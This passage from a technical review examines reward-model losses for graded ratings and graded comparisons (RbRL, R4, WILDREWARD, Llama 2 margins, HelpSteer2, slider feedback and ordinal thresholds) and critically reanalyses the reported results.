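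A follow-up from the same group undermines the earlier pattern. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which they describe as work in progress, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) used simulated ratings to tune RbRL. They compared two and six levels under five values of k and six rates of dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. They did this with two versions of the probability formula, the original and one based on the distance from the level's midpoint. The two versions are identical when all levels have the same width. Their tables allow 22 comparisons between two and six levels for each robot.

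| Robot | Settings in which six levels beat two |
|---|---|
| Walker | 21 of 22 |
| Quadruped | 22 of 22 |
| Cheetah | 7 of 22 |

In Quadruped, the finer scale now does better in every comparison, often by a wide margin. With the original formula and k = 1, the final score is 478 for six levels and 149 for two. In Cheetah, two levels do better in most comparisons, whereas three to seven did better with White's human ratings. Some of the Cheetah differences are tiny, and many entries rest on only three runs. Still, the preferred number of levels reversed for two of the three robots between two studies of the same method, so the original results are little evidence about granularity in general.

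Rose and colleagues blame unbalanced ratings for the cases where more levels hurt. RbRL collects its ratings early, when the robot still moves almost at random, so most clips land on the lowest levels and dominate the loss. Rose and colleagues also recommend a k near 1 because policies did well there. According to the algebra above, the loss does least to keep middle levels apart when k is near 1, but the quality of the final policy doesn't show whether those levels stayed apart.

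### Regression on the rating's number

A simpler approach, plain regression, treats the rating as a measurement. It codes bad, neutral and good as 0, 1 and 2 and minimises the squared difference between the reward and the code. With enough data, an item's reward approaches its average rating. This solves the problem of the missing unit, because the loss is lowest when the rewards for adjacent levels are exactly one apart and rises if they spread further.

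The drawback is the assumption that rating levels are equally spaced, which affects even the order of items. An answer that all raters call neutral gets the same reward as one that half call bad and half call good, just as these codes made the steady policy and the gambling policy equal.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) combines regression with RbRL's cross-entropy. The regression target is log(1 + α·S), where S is the rating summed over every step of the clip and α is 0.5. For a clip of 50 steps, the targets for bad, neutral and good are 0, 3.26 and 3.93, so the gap between bad and neutral is almost five times the gap between neutral and good. Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because it compresses large values. But using it also amounts to a strong assumption about value, of the kind that favours the steady policy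 over the gambling one.

Training adjusts the balance between the two losses through learned weights:

$$L = \frac{L_{CE}}{2\lambda_1^2} + \log\lambda_1 + \frac{L_{reg}}{2\lambda_2^2} + \log\lambda_2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ_1 to zero gives λ_1² = L_CE, and the same holds for the other pair. The loss that is currently smaller therefore gets the larger weight.

Wu and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots with two to six levels, 2,000 simulated ratings and ten runs per setting. The combination consistently beat RbRL and usually beat versions with only one of the losses, though regression alone sometimes came close. With a suitable number of levels, it also beat a policy trained on the true reward. But that result compares the best of five scales, picked afterwards for each robot, with a single baseline, so part of the lead comes from picking the best scale.

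Their argument for adding regression is weaker than their results. They say that cross-entropy ignores the order of levels and gives all wrong levels the same penalty. This is true of a classifier that scores each level independently, but RbRL computes all its probabilities from one predicted return. With five equal levels and k = 30, if a clip's predicted return is in the middle of the second level, the loss is 1.7 if the rater chose the third level, 5.3 for the fourth and 11.3 for the fifth. RbRL's loss is already larger for more distant mistakes, so the gains from regression need another explanation.

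### Learning only from the order of the levels

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, does not assign sizes to levels. At each training step, it draws one clip from each level, computes the clips' returns and ranks those returns from 0 upwards. It then minimises the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating.

In their example, three clips have the ratings 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. It has put the neutral clip below the bad one. The loss is

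$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The correct order gives a loss of 0. Swapping the good clip with the bad one gives 8/3, four times the loss from swapping neighbours.

Exact ranks don't change when returns move slightly, so they offer a gradient-based method nothing to follow. R4 replaces them with soft ranks, which change gradually while returns are close together. In the standard quadratic form of soft ranking, with two levels and a smoothing strength s, the loss is

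$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } |d| \le s,$$

where d is the return of the good clip minus that of the bad one. Once d exceeds s, the loss is 0 and training stops widening the gap. In practice, then, R4 asks for a minimum gap between levels. Its experiments set s to 1, and a penalty on large rewards discourages gaps much wider than needed. Soft ranks also have a blind spot, because if the bad clip leads by more than s, the loss is stuck at 1 with no gradient. The worked example has this problem if its whole-number ranks are what the soft ranking returned.

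The paper's theory assumes exact ranks, noise-free ratings, and a model flexible enough to represent the rater's true reward. According to *Proposition 1*, the true reward always minimises R4's loss but does not in general minimise RbRL's. Kharyal and colleagues base their proof of the second half on the claim that RbRL's loss is lowest only at thresholds and midpoints. That claim is wrong for the reasons given above, but the conclusion still holds. With noise-free ratings, RbRL pulls the predicted rewards of clips in the same level together, so a true reward that varies within a level does not minimise its loss.

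Kharyal and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a reward function minimises R4's loss exactly when it gives every higher-rated clip in the data a higher return than every lower-rated one. They call this set of solutions complete because it includes every reward function that fits the ratings, and minimal because no other loss could shrink it without further assumptions.

This is order consistency on the training data, the weakest of the three requirements for separation, and it does not determine the size of the gaps between levels. The theorem is as much about ratings as about R4, because error-free ratings of single items determine only the order of the levels. Any loss that produces definite gaps therefore relies on an assumption that the ratings don't supply.

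*Theorem 2* allows soft ranks to differ from exact ones by up to ε, as long as ε stays below (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2). The limit is 0.45 for three levels, 0.31 for ten and 0.26 for sixteen, so longer scales need more precise ranking. For noisy ratings, Kharyal and colleagues show that a clip's ideal rank equals its average rating. R4 then recovers the right order if truly better clips receive higher ratings on average, even when many single ratings are wrong. (The derivation ignores the fact that noisy ratings also affect which clips R4 draws together.)

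### R4 and RbRL in simulation

Kharyal and colleagues compared the two methods offline and online. Offline, they trained a reward model with each loss on the same fixed set of simulated ratings, with clips split evenly across four or six levels. Online, the robot kept learning while new ratings came in. They ran each method five times per task and scored the final policy by the true reward.

| Task | R4, final return | RbRL, final return | p-value for the learning curve |
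|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (offline) | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum (offline) | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah (offline) | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.015 |
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | below 0.001 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 0.020 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 0.003 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 0.217 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 0.493 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 0.006 |

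The p-values in the table compare the area under each run's learning curve. For the online tasks, Kharyal and colleagues require a value below 0.0125 to allow for multiple comparisons, and R4 meets this against RbRL in three of the six tasks. Their p-values for the final returns are lower, but too low for five runs. For the standing Walker, the means and spreads they report would give about 0.02, but they list 0.000. They seem to have counted episodes from the same run as independent.

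The offline tests compare the losses more fairly, because everything else was the same. Online, R4 had advantages unrelated to its loss, because it collected more ratings early in training and picked clips by a different rule. Its simulated rater also began with 16 levels for Walker's walking task and merged them to 10 after the first 40 ratings. Most of the levels lost in the merge were at the bottom, where steps were as small as 10 points, compared with 200 at the top. This fits the information calculation in the previous section, because an untrained robot produces mostly bad clips.

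In an appendix test on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, R4 performed about equally well with every number of levels tried, while RbRL's performance depended heavily on the number. Another test, on the pendulum, moved randomly chosen ratings up or down by one level. R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as RbRL with 10% altered.

Both tests cover a single task, but together with the reversals between White's and Rose's results, they suggest that researchers looking for the best number of levels were partly finding settings that suit RbRL's loss. R4 has no k to retune when the scale grows. It also draws one clip from every level at each step, so a level with many clips can't dominate as it does in RbRL. This sampling can't explain R4's lead on the balanced offline data, but it may matter with human ratings, where Kharyal and colleagues also found R4 ahead.

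### An ordinal loss for language models

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for text on four levels of user satisfaction. A language model, not a human rater, assigned the levels by inferring how satisfied users were from their follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. The levels are explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4). Peng and colleagues dropped a fifth, neutral level between 2 and 3, which left about 186,000 labelled answers.

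The loss splits the scale into three yes-or-no questions, namely whether the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Each has an ordinary logistic loss, so an answer labelled 3 counts as two times yes and one no. The reward adds up the predicted probabilities:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

If these are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. The same number comes from the implied probabilities of the four levels, which are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, because the formula computes the expected level.

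Peng and colleagues prefer this to standard regression because the loss doesn't assume uniform intervals between levels, but the reward formula does assume this. An answer certain to be a 2 gets the same reward as one equally likely to be a 1 or a 3. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, plain regression would converge to the same reward, the average level. The formula also treats the step from 2 to 3 as one unit, like the others, although Peng and colleagues removed a level between them.

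An expected level must lie between the lowest and highest levels, so differences between items shrink near the ends of the scale. In the three-level threshold model from earlier, with thresholds at −1 and 1 and levels numbered 1 to 3, items with underlying rewards of 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 have expected levels of 2.00, 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97. Equal reward increases of 1.5 therefore raise the expected level by 0.55, 0.32 and 0.10, so a policy trained on expected levels gains little from turning a good answer into an excellent one.

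The rewards carry information across prompts. Peng and colleagues took 948 held-out conversations with positive or negative feedback and measured how often a positive one received a higher reward than a negative one. Their model clearly beat reward models trained on pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, as one would expect if comparisons within a prompt leave each prompt's constant undetermined. But the test labels came from the same source and labelling procedure as their model's training data, which the competing models had not been trained on.

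The size of the reward difference was also informative. On a benchmark of answer pairs, the two rewards differed by at least 0.2 in about half of the pairs, and the model was right in 87% of those. After a two-parameter adjustment fitted on half of the data, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

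None of this isolates the effect of using four levels, because the main experiments never vary the loss or the number of levels. A binary classifier's log-odds rank answers, although Peng and colleagues dismiss earlier classifiers that separate satisfied from dissatisfied users as unable to do so. Merging their four levels into two would therefore have been an informative test.

Peng and colleagues did vary label quality. Users often react badly when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and the team corrected 572 such labels, 0.3% of the total. Without that correction, the share of test cases in which a smaller version of the model preferred the proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Extra rating levels would not have prevented this drop, which came from a systematic error in the labels.

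### Nine levels learned from comparisons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, use a nine-level scale that no human rater ever sees. Their Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model is a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and assigns a probability to each of the digits 1 to 9. The reward is the average digit. Training uses ordinary comparisons and maximises the probability that a digit drawn for the preferred answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer:

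$$P = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t).$$

If the preferred answer is equally likely to get a 6 or a 7, and the rejected answer a 5 or a 6, then P is 0.75, because a tie at 6 counts as a failure.

This objective pushes preferred answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, but it does not tie a 7 to any absolute level of quality. To do that, Chen and colleagues add labels of good, normal and bad, which assign an answer to the digits 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3. If the objective only required digits to fall in the right range, every digit in that range would count the same, and training would no longer push the model to distinguish a 7 from a 9. They therefore widen the rewarded region into a triangle, so that the objective still favours higher digits for the preferred answer and lower ones for the rejected answer. Pairs without quality labels can remain in the training data.

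The quality labels had little effect on ranking accuracy on general data. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.3 points for the three smaller models and rose by 0.7 points for the largest. Chen and colleagues suspect the labels were noisy, because an AI system had produced most of them and people had only corrected them. On role-playing conversations with more careful human labels, the average over their measures rose from 68.1% to 70.2%, though some of those measures directly score how well a model recognises good and bad answers.

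The quality labels had a larger effect on where scores fall. Experts selected 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. When trained without quality labels, the 32-billion-parameter model scored most good answers above 5 and most bad ones below 5. When trained with the labels, it scored good answers from 7 to 9 and bad ones from 1 to 3. Its calibration error, with the digits grouped into the three levels, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

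This is the most direct evidence that graded labels can separate levels in a language reward model. But the experts chose answers from the two extremes, which any decent reward model should tell apart, and the labels specified which digits the model should use. The two sets contain no normal answers, so they can't show whether the model separates the middle level from the levels on either side.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring each answer by the single most likely digit instead of the average digit, which cut accuracy by 9 to 18 points, mainly because of ties. Most of the model's ability to rank similar answers therefore comes from how it spreads probability across the levels, as nine distinct scores alone are too coarse. Using digits from 0 to 9 and narrowing the range for normal answers barely changed the average accuracy, which was 73.8% compared with 73.9% before.

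## How do graded comparisons set the size of reward differences?

When raters label items one at a time, the loss determines the size of the reward gaps, because calling one answer neutral and another good doesn't show how far apart they are. In a graded comparison, the rater describes that distance with a phrase such as "slightly better". Developers have turned these phrases into numbers either by choosing the numbers by hand or by learning them during training.

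### Three hand-set losses

Let Δ be the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other one. Plain Bradley–Terry training minimises −log σ(Δ), however strong the preference was. Three modifications take the strength into account:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

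The margin comes from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's open language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scaled loss. Afsharrad and colleagues trace soft labels to a 2024 report on Apple's language models and list typical constants for all three methods.

| Label | Margin m | Scale m | Soft label p |
|---|---|---|---|
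| Significantly better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | none given | 0.65 |

For a pair whose reward difference is currently 1, plain training has a loss of 0.31 and pushes the difference up with strength σ(−1) = 0.27.

A margin of m shifts the loss curve to the right by m. If the rater said "slightly better", the pair has the same loss (0.69) and push (0.50) as an ordinary pair with a difference of 0. If the rater said "significantly better", the loss is 2.13 and the push is 0.88. The loss is still 0.69 at Δ = m and keeps falling as the difference grows past m, so the margin isn't a target.

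Scaling multiplies the loss curve rather than shifting it. At any given reward difference, a "slightly better" rating produces the same loss and gradient as plain training, and a "significantly better" rating triples both.

Only the soft label gives a loss with its minimum at a finite reward difference. The minimum is where σ(Δ) = p, so Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for "slightly better" and 0.62, 1.73 and 2.94 for the other levels. If the pair with Δ = 1 was labeled "slightly better", it is close to the minimum, and the size of the gradient is only 0.02.

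The next table gives the push on the difference at two points. A negative number means that training makes the difference smaller.

| Loss | "Slightly better", Δ = 1 | "Slightly better", Δ = 3 | "Significantly better", Δ = 1 | "Significantly better", Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

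So a reward model can give a "slightly better" pair a reward difference of 10 and still have very low margin and scaled losses, because neither loss has a term that would shrink the difference.

### When raters disagree

The picture changes once the same pair, or many similar pairs, attract conflicting votes, because then every loss has a finite optimum. Suppose eight out of ten raters prefer A, two prefer B, and all ten use the same level of strength. These are the differences that minimise each loss:

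| Loss | All ten say "slightly better" | All ten say "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin | 2.15 | 4.10 |
| Scaled | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Soft label | 0.62 | 1.21 |

The margin and the soft label both turn a stronger rating into a larger reward difference. Scaling changes the difference only when one side feels more strongly than the other, because a weight of 3 on both sides cancels. If the eight say "significantly better" and the two say "slightly better", the weighted vote is 24 to 2, and the optimal difference rises from ln 4 = 1.39 to ln 12 = 2.48.

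Scaling also affects reward differences if training stops early. A triple weight acts like three times as many training steps on that pair, and once a pair's difference is well above zero, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each pair's difference could change independently, the difference for a "significantly better" pair would therefore end up about ln 3 ≈ 1.1 larger than for a "slightly better" one, regardless of when training stops. Raters did not specify this gap, which results from the weights and the stopping point.

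The soft label depends most heavily on its constants, because they directly set the reward difference the model is trained to match. A p of 0.75 would be a measurement if 75% of raters preferred the answer that one rater called slightly better, but the usual values are guesses. Afsharrad and colleagues criticize all three losses because someone has to choose the constants, and choose them again whenever the scale changes.

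### Llama 2's margins and the two clusters

Touvron and colleagues tested margins on Meta's comparison data. Raters had compared more than a million pairs of chatbot answers and marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. The team trained three helpfulness reward models, one without a margin, one with a large margin (the 3, 2, 1, 0 above), and one with a small margin (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0). They measured how often each model ranked held-out pairs the way the rater had.

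| Version | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is about half a point on average and 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. On the closest pairs, the large margin did slightly worse than no margin.

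The margin had a larger effect on the scores themselves. Touvron and colleagues plotted the rewards of the test answers and found that the margin pushed them towards the extremes, splitting them into two clusters. The larger margin split them more sharply. Although the labels had four levels of strength, using them this way left the reward model closer to a good-or-bad classifier. The likely reason, as the table of pushes shows, is that a margin increases the force separating a pair at every level above the lowest, and nothing limits how far "slightly better" pairs move apart. Touvron and colleagues recommended work on calibration, because the reinforcement learning algorithm they used can be sensitive to shifts in the reward distribution.

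The meaning of each level also drifted during the project. As the chatbot improved over fourteen weekly batches, raters chose "significantly better" less often and "negligibly better or unsure" much more often. Because the lowest level had a margin of 0, a growing share of the data was trained with the plain loss.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A graded comparison can be better or worse than two separate ratings, but most datasets contain only one kind of label. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same answers. Raters first scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-level scale, then chose whether one answer was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

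Three to five people judged each pair. The team averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three judgements were far apart, and then the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs.

The two kinds of label agree well, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings still had a consistent winner, so the comparisons also rank some answers that have the same rating.

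Wang and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on each kind of label and scored the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 answer pairs in which the better answer is known. In a second round, they started training the Bradley–Terry models from the finished regression model.

| Training loss | From the original language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
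| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

They conclude that the label format matters little as long as the loss makes full use of preference strength. That can't be the whole explanation, because the margin loss uses the same strengths as the scaled loss but did no better than the plain loss in the first round. One difference from Meta's setup is that the smallest margin here was 1 rather than 0, so the loss pushed even the closest pairs further apart. The differences in results may also be mostly noise, since chance alone accounts for half a point or more with about 3,000 test pairs, and each result comes from a single model with its own tuned learning rate.

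The advantage of scaling mostly disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the three losses in direct preference optimisation. The resulting chatbots scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled) on the Arena Hard test, with error bars of nearly 3 points either way.

RewardBench checks only the order of two answers, so it can't show which loss gets the size of the difference right. The rewards differed greatly in scale. Regression rewards mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best Bradley–Terry model, which the team had improved further by extrapolating its weights, gave the benchmark's answers rewards from −33.5 to 2.65.

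### Replacing the words with a slider

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, avoided verbal levels altogether. A person watches two robot movements, P and Q, and drags a slider towards the better one. The slider runs from −1 to 1, and its position ψ is supposed to be proportional to the reward difference:

$$\psi = \frac{r_P - r_Q}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

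Here δ is the largest reward difference between any two movements the robot could make. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of δ at which the slider reaches its end. For any difference larger than αδ, the slider stays there.

Treating the slider position as proportional to the reward difference is a much stronger assumption than any of the losses above make. A slider at 0.6 then means twice the reward difference of a slider at 0.3, so the answers give the ratios between reward differences, which their order alone does not. The rewards are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or height, so a noise-free answer between the two ends of the slider gives an exact equation for the weights, while an ordinary choice gives only an inequality. With ten features, ten suitable slider answers would determine all the weights up to a common multiplier, but no finite number of choices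 would.

In a simulated driving task with ten features, Wilde and colleagues compared the slider with a three-way choice between P, Q and "about equal". They measured the cosine similarity between the learned weights and the true ones, where 1 is perfect. When the program picked the most informative questions, the similarity after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the choice. With random questions, it was 0.75 with the slider and 0.64 with the choice. The simulated people deviated from the slider formula only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

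Real people were less precise. After pilot trials, the team set the noise to 0.35 for two studies, in which 18 and 14 participants taught a robot arm to serve a drink. Reward functions learned from the slider predicted new answers significantly better, though in the main analysis those answers also came from the slider. Participants didn't rate the movement the robot had learned significantly higher with either method. They found the three-way choice easier than the slider and no less expressive.

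Wilde and colleagues take the high noise as a sign that their model of the user may be inaccurate. If people bunch their answers near the middle, or jump to the end of the slider for any clear preference, their answers give the wrong proportions between reward differences even when each person is perfectly consistent. Estimating α corrects for where the slider reaches its limit, but not for a curved relationship between reward difference and slider position before that point.

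### Thresholds on the reward difference

Afsharrad and colleagues keep the verbal levels and let the data determine what they are worth. Their method is the threshold model for single ratings, applied to differences. From here on, Δ is the reward of the first answer minus the reward of the second, so it can be negative. Seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), need six thresholds ζ_−3 < ζ_−2 < ζ_−1 < ζ_1 < ζ_2 < ζ_3. Level 0, for roughly equal answers, lies between ζ_−1 and ζ_1. Level +1 lies between ζ_1 and ζ_2, and its probability is

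$$P(+1) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - \Delta).$$

For example, if the thresholds are ±1, ±3 and ±5 and a pair has a reward difference of 2, the rater says "slightly better" with probability 0.46, "equal" and "better" with probability 0.22 each, and "significantly better" with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.05 covers the three levels that favour the other answer.

The likelihood loss is the negative log probability of the level the rater chose. For a pair rated +1, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of 2, halfway between the thresholds, and for a pair rated +2 it is lowest at 4. If the difference for a "slightly better" pair grows to 6, training reduces it. The top level has no upper threshold, so its loss is −log σ(Δ − ζ_3), which is the margin loss with m = ζ_3.

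The margin loss can therefore be read as the likelihood that one response is rated at least a given amount better than the other, with the threshold set by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues say the loss lacks such an interpretation. For the intermediate levels, ordinal regression adds an upper limit on how much better the response is, and it learns both limits.

Their alternative, the all-threshold loss, treats every threshold as a separate yes-or-no question, much as Peng and colleagues did for user satisfaction, and adds up six logistic losses instead of assigning probabilities to levels. The two losses differ most in how they penalize large errors. If the rater said "slightly better" but the model's difference is −4, the likelihood loss is 5.2 and rises by about 1 for every further unit of error. The all-threshold loss is 9.7 and rises by about 3, because the difference is on the wrong side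 of three thresholds.

The printed formula for the all-threshold loss appears to contain an indexing error. It assigns a pair at level +1 to the interval between ζ_−1 and ζ_1, the same interval as a pair at level 0, while a pair at level −1 correctly gets its own interval. If the code has the same error, the loss was at a disadvantage in the experiments.

Both versions can force the thresholds to be symmetric, with ζ_−k = −ζ_k. If swapping two answers reverses a rater's judgement, then "better by at least k" at a difference of Δ must be as likely as "worse by at least k" at −Δ, which requires symmetric thresholds. Symmetry also halves the number of thresholds to learn. Training learns the logarithm of the gap between neighbouring thresholds, so every gap stays positive and the thresholds stay in order.

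### Why the scale runs away

The "slightly better" pair, with a reward difference of 2 between thresholds at 1 and 3, has a loss of 0.77. Doubling every reward and threshold puts the pair at 4, between 2 and 6, which raises the probability of its label to 0.76 and lowers the loss to 0.27. Multiplying the original values by ten lowers the loss to about 0.0001. As with plain comparisons, when the data are perfectly ordered, the loss keeps falling as the scale grows, so no finite solution is best.

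When the model makes a mistake, a larger scale increases the loss. If the same pair sits at 4, one level too high, multiplying by ten raises its loss from 1.5 to 10. Noisy labels would therefore limit the scale if the model couldn't memorise them, but a large network can memorise many of them. With no restraint, both the thresholds and the rewards in Afsharrad and colleagues' runs grew throughout training.

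To fix this, they add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. They claim this guarantees a finite best solution, but the formulas don't quite support that, because the penalty doesn't apply to rewards and the top level has no upper limit. A flexible enough model can still lower its loss by moving the rewards in "significantly better" pairs ever further apart. In practice the penalty worked. With λ at 0.1 or 1, rewards on held-out data settled between about 0 and 2 for preferred answers and between about −1 and −2 for rejected ones.

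Afsharrad and colleagues plot the learned thresholds but don't list their values, so readers can see how the thresholds settled but not the exact width of the "slightly better" range. The inner thresholds settled sooner than the outer ones. With λ = 1, all the thresholds converged early in training. With λ = 0.1, they stayed level for long stretches and then jumped. The rewards became unreliable during the jumps, so the team excluded those stages when choosing which version of a model to keep.

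The widths also depend partly on λ. A squared penalty shrinks each threshold in proportion to its size, so it compresses the outer levels more than the inner ones. To treat the learned thresholds as a measurement of what raters mean by "significantly better", one would have to show that the relative widths stay the same as λ varies.

### Does learning the thresholds help?

For the main test, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three open language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with six losses. They scored each reward model on two benchmarks of answer pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The ranking below uses each loss's average score over the twelve combinations of language model, dataset and benchmark.

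| Loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 69.4% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 69.1% |
| All-threshold | 68.0% |
| Likelihood, free thresholds | 67.6% |
| Soft label | 66.8% |

The symmetric version came first in seven of the twelve combinations. But the free version, which could have learned symmetric thresholds if they were best, did worse than two of the hand-set losses. This casts some doubt on whether the learned thresholds caused the improvement.

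The 1.7-point lead over the scaled loss could plausibly be due to chance, because every entry comes from one training run. In a noise experiment, the team moved a share of the HelpSteer2 labels one level up or down at random and retrained the symmetric model. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels moved, its RewardBench average was 84.3%, 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%. Moving every label can hardly have been better than moving three quarters of them, so swings of two to four points between runs seem to be normal.

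Afsharrad and colleagues present this experiment as evidence of robustness and say the thresholds absorb systematic bias. But the errors weren't systematic, since half raised the label and half lowered it. A simpler reading is that these benchmarks hardly depend on the fine steps of the scale. If a model ranks answers just as well after every strength label has moved by a step, we can't tell from its ranking accuracy whether it learned what the steps mean.

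Predicting the level itself is a better test. On held-out HelpSteer3 pairs, the symmetric model predicted the exact level about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%.

Wang and colleagues report that about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2 are at level 0 and another 33% are one level away. If the test set has the same mix, a program that always answers "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The model clearly beats this baseline, but by less than you might expect from the 72.5% figure. Raters couldn't choose level 0 in this dataset, so it consists of pairs where their judgements roughly cancelled out. The number of examples that Afsharrad and colleagues used indicates that they kept these pairs.

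They also tested whether one could train a reward model with a hand-set loss and add thresholds afterwards. They froze three such models, fitted thresholds to their reward differences, and got within one level on only 37% to 49% of the test pairs. They conclude that the rewards and thresholds must be learned together. But all three results are worse than always answering "equal", which suggests that the fitting went wrong, possibly because the slope of σ stayed fixed. If a frozen model's reward differences are large, the formula then gives nearly certain predictions, which makes the fitted thresholds worse. Fitting one multiplier for the rewards along with the thresholds would have avoided this problem.

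### Are the errors really smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the mistakes that two models trained on HelpSteer2 made on RewardBench. One model used plain Bradley–Terry and the other, an ordinal model, used symmetric thresholds. The plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly and the ordinal model 282. In those pairs, the plain model rewarded the worse answer more than the better one by an average of 3.827, and the ordinal model by 0.501, which is 87% less. The researchers infer that the ordinal model makes mistakes only on ambiguous pairs, and with low confidence.

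The error counts don't depend on the scale of the rewards, so they are a fair comparison of ranking. (They are hard to square with the main results, though. On 2,985 pairs, 282 errors would mean 90.6% accuracy, while the same method's reported average is 84.3% and only one of the four categories is above 90%. The average gives small categories as much weight as large ones, which may account for part of the gap.)

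The average margins are differences between raw rewards, and Afsharrad and colleagues report no step that puts the two models on a common scale. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.501 without changing any rankings. The trained policy would also stay the same if β were divided by 7.6.

The ordinal model and the plain loss probably produce rewards on different scales, because a penalty on the ordinal model's thresholds kept its rewards small and the plain loss has no thresholds to penalise. Without the penalty, the ordinal model's rewards became extreme. With it, the average rewards for preferred and rejected answers in the HelpSteer3 runs were only about 1 to 4 points apart. The ordinal model's largest error, 2.5, is therefore as big as a typical correct difference and hardly suggests low confidence.

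Dividing each model's largest errors by its average error gives a rough comparison that doesn't depend on scale. In the published figures, the plain model's largest errors were around 20, or 5.2 times its average, and the ordinal model's were around 2.5, or 5.0 times its average. After rescaling, the two sets of errors may look much the same. However, these ratios don't measure how large the errors are compared with each model's correct differences, and confidence depends on that comparison.

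A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its average absolute difference over all the benchmark pairs, much as Razin and colleagues normalised their reward models before comparing variances. Suppose the plain model's average difference is 15 and the ordinal model's is 2. Both would have a relative error of about 0.25, and the 87% reduction would disappear. If the averages were 5 and 2, the relative errors would be 0.77 and 0.25, and the ordinal model would be far better.

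Another option is to fit one multiplier per model on separate comparisons, so that σ of the rescaled reward difference matches how often the model is right, and then count the errors each model makes with more than 90% confidence. Either analysis should include the margin, scaled and soft-label models, because plain Bradley–Terry ignores the strength labels and is the weakest baseline available. It should also include the ordinal model trained with λ = 0. If that model's raw errors are as large as the plain model's, the reduction comes from the penalty rather than the graded labels.

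## When does finer feedback provably help, and when does binary feedback do better?

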